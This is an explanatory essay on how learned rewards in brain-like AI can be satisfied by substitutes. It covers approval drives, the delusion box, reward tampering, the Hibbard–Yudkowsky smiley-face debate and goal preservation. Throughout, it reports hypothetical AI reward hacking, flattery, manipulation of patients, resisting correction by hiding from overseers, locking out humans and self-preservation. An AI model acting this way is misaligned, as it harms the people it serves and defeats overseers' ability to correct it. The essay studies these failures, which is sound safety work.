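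*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also supports the claim that approval shapes behaviour. It defends the view that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval passed norms on by working as reinforcement and punishment. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post on approval, objected that approval explains why people follow norms, but explains less well why they punish others for breaking harmless ones, such as rules of fashion, because nobody would expect approval for punishing someone until punishing was already common.

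Byrnes replied that anger probably came first. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, they get in each other's way and become angry. People then learn that getting angry at someone shows what you care about, so scolding a person in baggy jeans becomes a way to impress people who dislike baggy jeans. He concedes that he has not worked out every step. If he is right, a machine without the human response to enemies might follow norms faithfully but lack one of people's original reasons for enforcing them. Whether that is a defect depends on how much its makers want it to enforce norms.

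### Closing one's eyes to the spider

Byrnes's most useful idea for the problem of substitutes concerns where in the brain generalisation happens. In his example, evolution could build a circuit that detects a big spider in view and sends out a negative reward. It could not build one that directly detects a spider behind the wardrobe, because nothing the eyes or ears pick up marks that situation. The brain can link the hidden spider to the visible one only because thinking about them involves many of the same ideas.

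Suppose this resemblance affects only the brain's learned predictions, not the reward signal itself. At first, someone who sees the spider and shuts her eyes will still expect something bad. But no negative reward arrives while her eyes are shut, so the learning rule corrects the prediction a little each time, and she gradually learns that shutting her eyes is enough to deal with a spider. If the prediction starts at −1, the outcome is 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the prediction reaches about −0.35 after ten rounds and about −0.12 after twenty.

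Now suppose the brain also generalises before the reward signal, which Byrnes calls generalisation upstream of the reward signals. A predictor learns from the visible spider and passes its output to the inborn circuit, which treats that output much as it treats the sight of a spider. The thought that a spider is behind the wardrobe then produces a real negative reward every time. The later learning has nothing to correct, so she stays afraid until she believes the spider has gone.

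On this account, sympathy and approval work in the same way. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering in another country. A thought alone can also bring a rush of pleasure, as when someone realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment. The internal model in the grid experiments is a simple case of this, because it produces reward when the caregiver is absent.

If the robot on the ward loses reward only while its camera shows a patient in distress, the easiest way to avoid the loss is to turn the camera away. If it loses reward for as long as it believes the patient is in distress, turning the camera away doesn't help. Basing reward on the robot's belief instead of its camera input is an improvement, but it also gives the robot a reason to tamper with that belief, which Herd and colleagues call representation hacking.

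People already do a mild version of this. Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and *Social drives 1* lists several ways to stop the unpleasantness without helping. People can think about something else, focus on the sufferer's deformities rather than his face, come to see him as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that he is doing fine. Upstream generalisation does not prevent any of these, because it can only act on the thought of a suffering person, and they all remove or change that thought.

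Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. His partial explanations include love, anxiety that pulls attention back to whatever is wrong, and a general drive to think about other people. People also enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, which he traces to Approval Reward.

Making sympathy stronger may not help. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares distress to litter in a park. A person will pick up one piece to make the place pleasant again, but if somebody has emptied a dumpster there, she will walk to another part of the park. A robot with overwhelming sympathy might likewise avoid the worst-off patients.

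Sympathy can cause harm even when it works as intended. A machine driven by sympathy would naturally aim for people to feel pleasure and no displeasure, so a capable one might end up giving people heroin by force, as in the example from Herd and colleagues. Byrnes thinks sympathy pushes humans in this direction too, for example towards slipping an unhappy friend a drug against his wishes, but that their concern for approval and for other people's preferences usually outweighs it. A person or robot that cares about someone's feelings is also easy to manipulate by faking those feelings.

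### Who counts as a person?

A drive that makes people's happiness rewarding is useless if the system cannot tell what a person is. Programmers who write a drive before the system has learned anything face the same problem evolution did. An adult's idea of a friend called Rita is a pattern of brain activity learned during that adult's lifetime, so the adult's genes cannot contain a reference to it. Something has to connect the inborn drive to the learned idea.

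*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* illustrates one solution with young geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on an object it sees and then follows it around. Byrnes proposes that this takes three steps:

1. A crude inborn detector in the gosling's visual system reacts to anything roughly like a mother.
2. Whenever the detector fires during those three hours, it trains a more refined recogniser to give whatever is in view a high score.
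3. After that the recogniser stops learning, and inborn circuits reward the gosling for being near whatever scores highly.

The crude signal only has to be right during one short period, and in nature it almost always is, because goslings see their mother then. When people have taken the mother away, goslings have imprinted on boots and boxes instead. The detector was no worse than before, but the surroundings no longer made up for its crudeness, and the gosling's later learning could not correct the mistake. Byrnes offers this as a plausible exercise and admits that he has not read deeply in the research on imprinting.

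Experience corrects other reactions more easily, such as the fear some small children have of adults they don't know. Byrnes suggests that an inborn detector triggers fear by default when it detects an adult, but that the inborn circuits defer to the rest of the brain once it predicts comfort. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child learns to expect a pleasant time, and on the next visit that expectation suppresses the fear. A designer would prefer this arrangement to the gosling's wherever the first impression is likely to be wrong, but anyone who can arrange pleasant experiences could exploit it.

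Humans' detectors for fellow people seem to respond to faces, gait, the sounds of speech and soft touch, as Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. They reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people and cultures differ about cases in between, such as flies. Motives also affect the outcome. Someone who thought of bees as little automatons may start to care about them because her friends do. Byrnes also speculates that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit one another. Nobody can examine those minds to check, but the guess suggests how far the boundary of what seems like a person might move.

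Errors can go either way:

- **Indifference to people.** The system fails to class a human being as someone who matters. People have managed this with slaves, and a machine could treat people's welfare as most of us treat the welfare of bacteria.
- **Concern for things.** The system spends effort on something that has no welfare. Byrnes's silly example is a teddy bear. His serious one is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient.

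He doesn't claim to know who should count, and notes that people disagree about this with each other and with their own past selves. The errors also differ in motive. Not seeing someone as a person can relieve unpleasant sympathy, so people have a motive to make that mistake. He thinks the motive to see happy persons where there are none is weak, because we seldom go out of our way to imagine cheerful objects so as to share their joy. But a robot that earned reward for every being it believed to be happy would have a strong motive to believe in happy toys if they were easier to produce than happy patients.

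Engineers, unlike evolution, could connect existing software that detects faces and human speech directly to the drives, and tune it to people rather than animals. Byrnes leans towards this tuning, reasoning that most people want animals treated well, so a machine that cared about people would also treat animals well when that required no sacrifice. But the software would still respond to signs of a person, and a recording has many of those signs.

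### Why a loving family is not enough

A child responds to kindness by growing kinder partly because of machinery she was born with. A machine will have that response only if somebody builds it, so a kind upbringing cannot replace the social drives. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human families, with affection and patient discipline, and some of these cases ended in serious injuries.

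The grid experiments also assume a socially motivated learner. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's formula counts the caregiver's approval as reward from the start. Without that term, the caregiver's approval of 0.4 would have had no effect, however often it was given.

It is also unclear which drives to install. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the brain probably has many highly specific training signals, each built by evolution to teach some part of the cortex what the animal needs. Byrnes thinks a machine could do without most of the social drives, including loneliness and play. The first version would probably get some drives wrong, and a system that differs from people in even a few drives might turn out differently under the same upbringing.

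Upbringing still matters, as differences between cultures and the damage done by terrible orphanages show, but it is slow. If a brain-like system could run 1,000 times faster than a brain, it could live through the equivalent of 20 years in about a week. But 5,000 hours of live conversation with a human parent would take about 30 weeks, even if the parent never slept. Developers who skipped the conversations would be far ahead, unless many copies could talk to many people at once and pool what they learned. In his notes, Byrnes suggests a mixture that needs less live conversation, in which the system also watches many videos. Videos could teach it sympathy, but approval requires a person reacting to the system itself.

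A brain-like machine would keep learning after its makers released it, as children do after they move to another city, and it would drop habits that no longer brought reward. Its upbringing can shape what it does at first, but over time its drives and environment would probably matter more.

### Does approval-seeking turn into flattery?

Suppose a robot's makers build it to want the approval of a sensible man called Hugh. They have far more control over whose approval it wants than parents have over whom their teenager admires, but they cannot easily control which of Hugh's reactions it learns from. He sometimes approves because the robot was honest, sometimes because it was quick, and sometimes because it told him what he had hoped to hear, so the only thing these occasions share is his approval.

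Byrnes therefore expects the robot to learn how to make a good impression on Hugh. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because the impression the robot makes directly affects what Hugh does next, and a system that constantly predicts people's reactions will learn this early. He warns that a system motivated by immediate approval becomes a flatterer, as a chatbot can when its raters are mistaken, while one motivated by eventual approval has a reason to brainwash people into approving.

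Approval does not always have this effect in people, many of whom tell their friends unwelcome truths. Byrnes explains this partly by suggesting that pride in honesty can start from something other than social reward. A man who loves the taste of wine comes to admire people who know about wine, and then takes pride in being someone they would admire. In the same way, someone who hates feeling confused could come to admire clear and truthful people, and then take pride in his own honesty. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulous himself in this way. A machine with a built-in dislike of confusion might also come to value honesty like this.

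He admits that this is a convoluted way to make something honest, and he is unsure how private taste turns into social pride. The evidence for it is largely his own temperament, and he also explains things for a living. Still, his favourite plan is to build a system along these lines. It would be a blunt truth-seeker that tells people what it has learned about the dangers of AI and leaves the decisions to them. He says he expects the plan to fail, but every other plan he can think of looks worse to him.

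### When nobody can catch it

Much human decency exists among people who can catch each other doing wrong. Suppose someone gains 1 unit by lying and loses 50 if she is caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, her expected loss is 5, so she tells the truth. If the chance is 0.1%, her expected loss is only 0.05, and she lies if nothing else restrains her. A machine much cleverer than the people around it could make that chance arbitrarily small.

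In his notes, Byrnes argues both sides of whether his honesty depends on fear of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that he would stop being honest if he were sure of getting away with it. But he feels the same shame about lies that nobody would mind, and he hardly worries about annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that fear of discovery is not his main motive and that he cares about honesty because it is part of how he sees himself. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. A fan cannot become worthy of a cartoon hero by brainwashing the hero, so this kind of motive gives no reason to seek control over whoever does the approving.

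On the other hand, people with unchecked power often behave badly, and people cut off from all company can lose their bearings. Perhaps pride in one's virtues needs an occasional reminder from someone who could object. Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through three decades with a great deal of power in Singapore. But one politician is not much evidence, and Lee never had the kind of advantage over other people that a superintelligent machine might have. Byrnes concludes that motives of this sort can hold up under extreme differences in power, but that they do not arise automatically. He distinguishes them sharply from caution, since a ruthless machine that was only afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a reliable plan.

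A machine with both sympathy and respect for norms might still go wrong without breaking a norm. If it wanted everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible, and people objected to being given heroin, it could encourage small changes in what they find acceptable until nobody objected. Byrnes replies that a system which cared about human norms and could plan ahead would notice where the small changes were leading and count that against them. That seems right if its respect for norms covers how they change over the years as well as how it behaves today. The outcome also depends on the balance between the drives. Sympathy would override everything else if it were extremely strong and do nothing if it were extremely weak, so a workable strength presumably lies in between, though nobody yet knows how to find it.

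## How can an image or a simulation satisfy a learned motivation?

However well its makers balance a robot's drives, the drives respond only to the signals they receive. The care robot detects a patient's contentment through a series of steps. The patient feels well and smiles, light from her face enters the camera, software finds a smile in the image, the robot's model of the ward classes her as happy, and the reward signal rises. A substitute can replace the real input at any step, and the later steps will still work as the makers intended.

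### Where a substitute can enter

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sort such failures by where they occur in the chain from the state of the world, through the agent's observation and its reward function, to the reward signal. They note that most of their examples are hypothetical.

At the start of the chain, the substitute can be a real scene that the machine has chosen or a person has arranged. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for seeing no dirt could point its sensors at the clean part of the room. Its readings would be accurate, but the rest of the carpet would still be dirty. The care robot could spend its day beside the one patient who laughs at everything, or a visitor could stage a scene by handing out chocolate whenever the robot rolls past.

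An agent can tamper with its own sensors. For example, a surveillance system rewarded for seeing little crime could short-circuit its cameras. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a garden where each tomato plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for each plant that looks watered, but it can also walk into a square with a bucket, which covers its head and makes every plant look watered. If all the plants start watered and the agent keeps the bucket on for 50 steps, about 78% of them will dry out while its reward stays at the maximum. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same garden for agents built on language models.

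The garden's designers ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a trick rather than an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. In both cases, the agent sees a garden full of watered plants and collects the same reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests a more natural test, in which an agent in a detailed physics simulation could learn to alter the light around it.

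The software that interprets the picture is the next weak point. Everitt and Hutter imagine a factory robot that sticks up pieces of coloured tape until its reward function registers the job as done. They took the idea from Evtimov and colleagues, who altered stop signs to fool self-driving cars. The tape only has to trigger the features the software uses, so it need not look like a finished job to a person. A photograph of a smiling patient is a milder case, because it might briefly fool a person too.

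A better recogniser would reject the tape and probably the photograph. It might check that the face moves, the patient answers questions, and she remembers yesterday's conversation. A good enough simulation would pass all these checks. It fits the robot's concept of a happy patient, as far as the robot has learned it, so the robot's perception is no longer at fault.

The reward itself is at the end of the chain. Everitt and Hutter describe an automated system administrator that finds a variable in the computer's memory tracking its reward. Changing the variable raises its reward far beyond the normal range, so the administrator encrypts the whole system with its own key to stop anyone from lowering the number. This kind of change affects only the reward at that moment, but a change to the reward function can last. For example, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer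 might write its own update. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later divided the problem into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs.

At least one early program, Eurisko, did change its own standards. Doug Lenat developed it in the late 1970s to search for interesting discoveries, and it could rewrite its own rules and goals. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts that Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then met the new goal by doing nothing.

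### Four kinds of goal change

In all these cases a system ends up pursuing something other than what its makers had in mind. Herd and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this can happen as a system learns. Two of them are side effects of learning, and in the other two the system makes the change on purpose:

| | The motivation changes | The picture of the world changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
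| Through ordinary learning | Motivation drift: someone learns to like mushrooms | Representation drift: someone decides that cows are pets too, and should have the same protection |
| On purpose | Motivation hacking: a system edits its own goals or reward mechanism so that they are easier to satisfy | Representation hacking: a system builds a virtual environment whose sense data indicate success |

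Herd and colleagues use "wireheading" for both deliberate kinds. The word comes from a 1969 story by Larry Niven about people who run an electric current into their brain's pleasure centres. Eurisko's overnight change looks like motivation hacking, though a program of that period probably didn't change anything "on purpose" in their sense. The care robot is representation hacking if it pins up the photographs itself, but if a visitor does it, none of the four terms applies, because the robot has changed neither its goals nor its recogniser, which has only misidentified a picture.

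### The simulated rabbits

A simulation can have value to a learning system because value spreads by association. Herd and colleagues see a benefit in this, since it can let values survive a large change in a person's beliefs about the world. For example, a Christian who loses her faith often goes on helping the poor, because helping has become rewarding in itself and no longer depends on the belief that first justified it.

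But the same process can attach value to things that merely resemble what she valued. Herd and colleagues imagine an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies. It might decide that its time is better spent simulating bunnies than creating places that meet the biological needs of physical ones. They argue that simulations can be made as similar to the real thing as one likes, "at least along most dimensions", so value would tend to spread to them as well.

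For example, suppose the agent describes whatever it meets by five features: fur, long ears, hopping, a twitching nose and a living body. In training, all five always appear together, and a reward of 1 follows. If the agent predicts reward by adding up a learned value for each feature, ordinary learning gives each feature an equal value of 0.2. A simulated rabbit has every feature except a living body, so the agent values it at 0.8, compared with 1 for a live rabbit. If running the simulation costs a hundredth as much as housing and feeding a live rabbit, the budget for one live rabbit buys 100 simulated ones, which the agent values at 80 in total.

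The agent chooses the simulation here, although it values the animal more, because the simulation is worth more per unit of effort. Further training on live rabbits would not help, because the five features would still always occur together. If the trainers also showed the agent simulated rabbits and gave no reward for them, the value of the living body would rise to 1 and the values of the other four features would fall to 0. That would protect the agent until it met a simulation that also passed its test for a living body.

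How much this matters for a real system depends on how much weight the system gives to whatever the simulation lacks, which the argument doesn't establish. Herd and colleagues cite the popularity of video games as "at least weak evidence" that people enjoy representation hacking. This evidence is weak because few people who enjoy war games would like to fight in a war, so for many players the game isn't a substitute for anything. Hand-written goals would not spread by association, but designers would have to define them carefully enough that no simulation could fulfil them.

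### The delusion box

Would an agent choose the substitute if it were free? Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, answered this in 2011 for four kinds of idealised agent. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a small program, d, to the box. If the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

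o = d(oᵉ)

At first d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that ignores the world completely. Each agent considers every computable world that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which no actual computer could do. The four agents differ only in what they count as utility and how they weigh the future.

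A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation. It can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so the question is only how sure it must be that the box is there. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), since even a world without a box cannot pay more than 1. The agent will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when

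P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The confidence threshold is 67% if honest work yields 0.5 on average and 91% if it yields 0.9, so an agent that does well honestly needs to be more confident. But as long as honest work yields less than 1, some level of confidence is enough.

A goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the box could produce the right observations in 3 steps, while achieving the goal in the world takes 10. The agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or just under 1%. The longer the goal takes to achieve in the world, the less evidence the agent needs before it uses the box.

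A prediction-seeking agent earns utility each time it correctly forecasts its next observation. If it has a delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations, it uses the box to show itself something monotonous, which is easier to predict than the world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It aims to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and the box shows it only what its own program produces, so after learning that there is a box it would learn nothing more. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), this argument holds only if the box cannot produce truly random observations and the agent cannot already predict the world. Given a source of pure noise, an agent that looks for surprises could keep watching it for ever.

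Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs, and Hibbard repeats the caution in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The argument about reinforcement-learning agents is still hard to fault if the agent controls the channel through which its reward arrives. The argument about goal-seeking agents depends on Ring and Orseau's choice to define the goal by the agent's observations. An agent whose goal concerned the patients themselves, as represented in its model of the world, might choose differently.

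Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would be alarming as a care robot, because it would have no interest in whether patients were content. It might even provoke them, since it would learn most from whichever patient did something unexpected. It resists the box because it is curious, and curiosity doesn't guarantee that it cares about the right things.

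A robot that deludes itself could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose own code the environment can read and rewrite. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a box that can falsify its observations behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it keeps receiving the maximum reward only while its code stays intact. It can also keep watching for threats, since it has to falsify only the reward part of what it observes. A goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it can no longer see threats. It might therefore look for a safe state first, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Herd and colleagues similarly warn that a system that had hacked its own motivation would be motivated to stay in existence, and that the only certain way to avoid human interference is to eliminate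 humans.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling galaxy

Yudkowsky's smiley-face example began as a criticism of Hibbard's 2001 plan. In a draft chapter on AI as a global risk, which he shared for comments in 2006, he used the plan as his example of a technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that such an intelligent machine would not be fooled, and accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of network. Even that kind of network, he added, could learn to tell a smiley from a human face.

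Yudkowsky replied in a June 2006 email that even a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the army's tanks. The mistake looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers intended. An early machine cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody gets the chance to mark one as wrong. By the time it can, the smiley-faces will far outnumber the programmers' frowns.

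In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore shares Hibbard's incredulity. Herd and colleagues reply that a machine cannot apply its full intelligence to its goals if humans have coded the system that directs that intelligence. This seems right about the 2001 plan, in which the "relatively simple" machines do the learning and the intelligent ones inherit the result. However clever the later machine is, its reward would still come from the earlier one's judgement.

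By 2006 Hibbard had changed the plan. In a 2004 version, which Yudkowsky's emails quote, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. A second set learns what makes those people happy. Hibbard now rejected hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it had to end badly. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the versions. In his second email he replaced the smiley-faces with molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

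The revision is better than Yudkowsky acknowledged, because people can correct the recogniser when odd cases turn up. But feedback from anything the system classifies as human also affects what it counts as human, so if it mistakes a talking doll for a person, the doll's agreement reinforces the mistake.

Hibbard also asked for a fairer test of his ideas, with a machine that recognises people as accurately as any human does and keeps relearning how to do so. It should treat the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The rules close some loopholes, but none of them prevents the machine from changing living people.

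Six years later, Hibbard reached this conclusion himself in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He acknowledges that a machine built to maximise people's "long-term life satisfaction" would modify them to be easier to satisfy. He calls this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already described. He adds that the argument about smiley-faces is moot now that he has admitted the true error.

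Smiley-faces and people modified to smile are different failures, because only the first depends on a recognition error. Smiley-faces work only if the recogniser mistakes them for smiling people, so a better recogniser would exclude them. The modified people are in fact smiling, so even a recogniser that was right about every face would count them. Yudkowsky made much the same point when he imagined a machine wiring human faces into permanent smiles.

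### Changing the patient

A machine could alter people without surgery or superintelligence. Yampolskiy lists psychological manipulation, along with physical change, among the ways a machine could raise its reward. At the extreme, he writes, machines could make humanity perfectly happy with the universe as it is and collect the reward without doing anything difficult.

Hibbard's original column suggests that it might be dangerous to build machines that want to be with us, since people sometimes want to be alone. He proposed instead rewarding a machine when people want to be with it, so that it would attract company and not force itself on anyone. But a robot on a hospital ward could earn this reward by leaving a patient with no other company. It could do this in small ways, such as failing to pass on a message from her sister or mentioning that the chaplain seemed rushed. The patient would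 then be sincerely glad to see the robot, and every sensor would detect this correctly.

A ban on changing people would not solve the problem, because good care changes them too. A physiotherapist teaches a patient to enjoy walking again, and a doctor may prescribe a drug that lifts her mood. These changes differ from the effect of the withheld message partly in whether she would agree to them if she understood them, which the robot cannot infer from a smile. Hibbard's two-layer system comes closer because it asks for people's agreement, but it does so after the machine has had a chance to influence them.

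### Goslings, gulls and giant eggs

Animals also accept substitutes. A gosling that has imprinted on a boot is much like the machine in Hibbard's 2001 plan, because in both, a recogniser that stopped learning early still determines what the whole animal or machine finds rewarding.

Some substitutes attract animals more strongly than the real thing. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found examples in the mid-twentieth century. An oystercatcher, a wading bird, tried to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own and neglected the real one. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, and they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. They also occur by accident, as when male jewel beetles in Australia tried to mate with brown beer bottles.

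The usual explanation is that the animal follows a rule that worked well enough in the cases its ancestors met. If slightly larger eggs tend to hatch healthier chicks, a preference for larger eggs is useful, and because giant plaster eggs don't occur in nature, selection never set an upper limit on that preference. The same could happen with the simulated rabbits. If the agent's valuation rises with the strength of each feature, a simulation with fur, ears, hopping and nose all at twice their natural strength is worth 1.6, against 1 for the live animal. The agent would prefer the simulation even if both were equally hard to get.

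In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them press a lever to switch on the current. Yampolskiy reports that the rats pressed it without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost all interest in food and water, which eventually killed them. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment for reinforcement-learning agents, since in both cases an action raises the reward directly.

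The comparison is weaker in other respects. Tinbergen made the rods and eggs himself, and the gull chicks did not search for better rods. A machine that plans can search for whatever its recogniser scores highest, faster than anyone checks the results, so the animal cases understate the risk. On the other hand, a chick's response to red is largely inborn and relies on very few cues, while a recogniser trained on millions of pictures uses many and will probably not respond to a painted rod. The altered stop signs show that it can still be fooled, in ways that people find much harder to guess than a chick's response to red.

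Animals and machines also differ in how their mistaken preferences get corrected. If giant plaster eggs became common, oystercatchers that preferred them would leave fewer chicks, and the preference would weaken over many generations. Engineers can retrain a robot in an afternoon, but they can only train it to reject the substitutes they have noticed.

People are probably the closest comparison, since they make their own substitutes. Yampolskiy calls them "notorious users" of delusion boxes and lists television, books, photographs and virtual worlds as examples. Most people still don't give up everything else for drugs. Herd and colleagues attribute this partly to drugs' limited ability to keep rewarding their users over the long term, and expect that a machine able to edit its own reward would not have this limit. Unlike the oystercatcher, people usually know what they are looking at, yet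 pornography arouses them even when they know it is not a partner.

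## Would a system that knows the difference still accept the substitute?

People can respond to a picture that they know is only a picture, so a system that recognises a substitute may still accept it. Herd and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Someone offers you, without any deception, an implant that will make every moment feel profound, beautiful and intensely pleasurable. It pauses long enough for you to meet your physical needs, and it has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs.

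Whether you should accept the implant depends on how you judge the future. If you want the largest total of future reward, you should accept, because the implant would give you far more than any ordinary life. But you would stop caring about your children or your work, and your present goals for them would go unmet, so you should refuse if you judge the future by what you care about now.

Everitt and colleagues write these two ways of deciding as formulas. Suppose a system decides at step k and plans as far as step m. S is the state of the world at each step, and R is the reward function, which some plans would change partway through.

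| | Reward-summing rule | Present-goal rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the plan with the highest total of | Rₜ(Sₜ) for every step t from k + 1 to m | Rₖ(Sₜ) for every step t from k + 1 to m |
| Which reward function scores the future | The one the system will have by then | The one it has today |
| Care for the patients for ten days | 30 | 30 |
| Rewrite the reward function and neglect them | 100 | 0 |

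The scores in the table are invented. In this example, the care robot's present reward function gives 3 for a day of good care and 0 for a day of neglect, while the rewritten one gives 10 for any day. Under either rule, the robot correctly predicts that rewriting would bring it a total of 100, but under the present-goal rule this prediction doesn't affect its choice.

### Protecting a goal that is wrong

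Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose the present-goal rule, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues work out its consequences in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. It changes to the correct version if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

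An agent that follows the reward-summing rule sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Under the present-goal rule, the outcome depends on whether the agent takes into account that its future self will act on whatever reward function it then has. If it does, it avoids the user, because being corrected would make it stop collecting rocks, and it spends the episode gathering the wrong objects. If it instead plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

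The present-goal rule removes the incentive to rewrite a goal but can add an incentive to defend a bad one. On the ward, a robot that counts photographs as happy patients might hide from the technician who has come to correct the error. A robot that plans as though its goal will never change avoids this problem, but it also makes no effort to protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to choose between the two designs, depending on which risk matters more.

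The result also depends on three assumptions:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- **It carries no information about the world.** Otherwise an agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- **It scores states of the world.** It does not score what the agent's later reward function will be.

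If nurses treated a hospital robot differently depending on its settings, the privacy assumption would fail. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions often won't hold completely, and suggest judging case by case how much that matters. A small violation probably does little harm if tampering brings little advantage, but their diagrams show only when there is no motive to tamper, not how strong the motive is when an assumption fails.

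### Rewards for inputs and rewards for beliefs

The present-goal rule protects the reward function, but the robot could leave that function alone and still cover the camera. Whether that increases its reward depends on what the function takes as input. The essayist Tomasik (2014) distinguishes rewards for raw inputs from rewards for beliefs about the world. The part of an animal's brain that makes sugar taste good also responds to a convincing artificial sweetener. A person knows that sweeteners exist, reads "artificial" on the packet and trusts that labels are usually accurate. If her reward depended on actually eating sugar, the sweetener would not satisfy her.

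In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard turned this into a design. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then uses the model to compute the utility of a situation. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but infers are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cares about them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his picture of them inaccurate. Watching a film doesn't count as this kind of delusion, because it only changes his picture of a make-believe world.

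He then tests the idea on two tiny artificial worlds. In one, the agent observes a yes-or-no fact that stays the same for three steps out of four and is set at random on the fourth. The agent earns 1 unit of utility each time it predicts the fact correctly. It can also overwrite its own observations, a simple version of the delusion box. An agent that keeps watching predicts correctly on three steps and guesses on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875 per step. An agent that overwrites its observations has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The agent therefore chooses not to overwrite them.

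Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. They also depend on the world being partly unpredictable. In a world without chance, an agent would gain nothing from further observation once it had learned an accurate model. Hibbard does prove that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing outside it can read or alter its program, and it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

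In a 2013 note, Hibbard applies the same reasoning to himself. He avoids methamphetamine because he can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. He adds that the approach needs an accurate model, though an agent without one has simpler problems, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair.

Beliefs are harder to fake than inputs, at least for animals. Tomasik notes that someone running from a predator can't decide to believe he is relaxing on a beach. But he can do things he expects to change his beliefs, such as joining a cult or listening only to news that agrees with him. To test this case, Tomasik adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine into one that makes people believe that they, their families and the world are perfectly happy when they are not.

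Whether someone plugs in depends on what else she cares about. One of Tomasik's sample utility functions gives a parent's own happiness a weight of 1 and the happiness of each of her two children a weight of 0.5. Suppose the machine would raise her happiness by 4 and, because she would no longer be there, lower each child's by 5. By her present weights, the change is worth 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −1, so she refuses. If she gave each child a weight of 0.3, it would be worth +1 and she would plug in. So to refuse a substitute, she needs not only foresight but also to care enough about something the machine would neglect.

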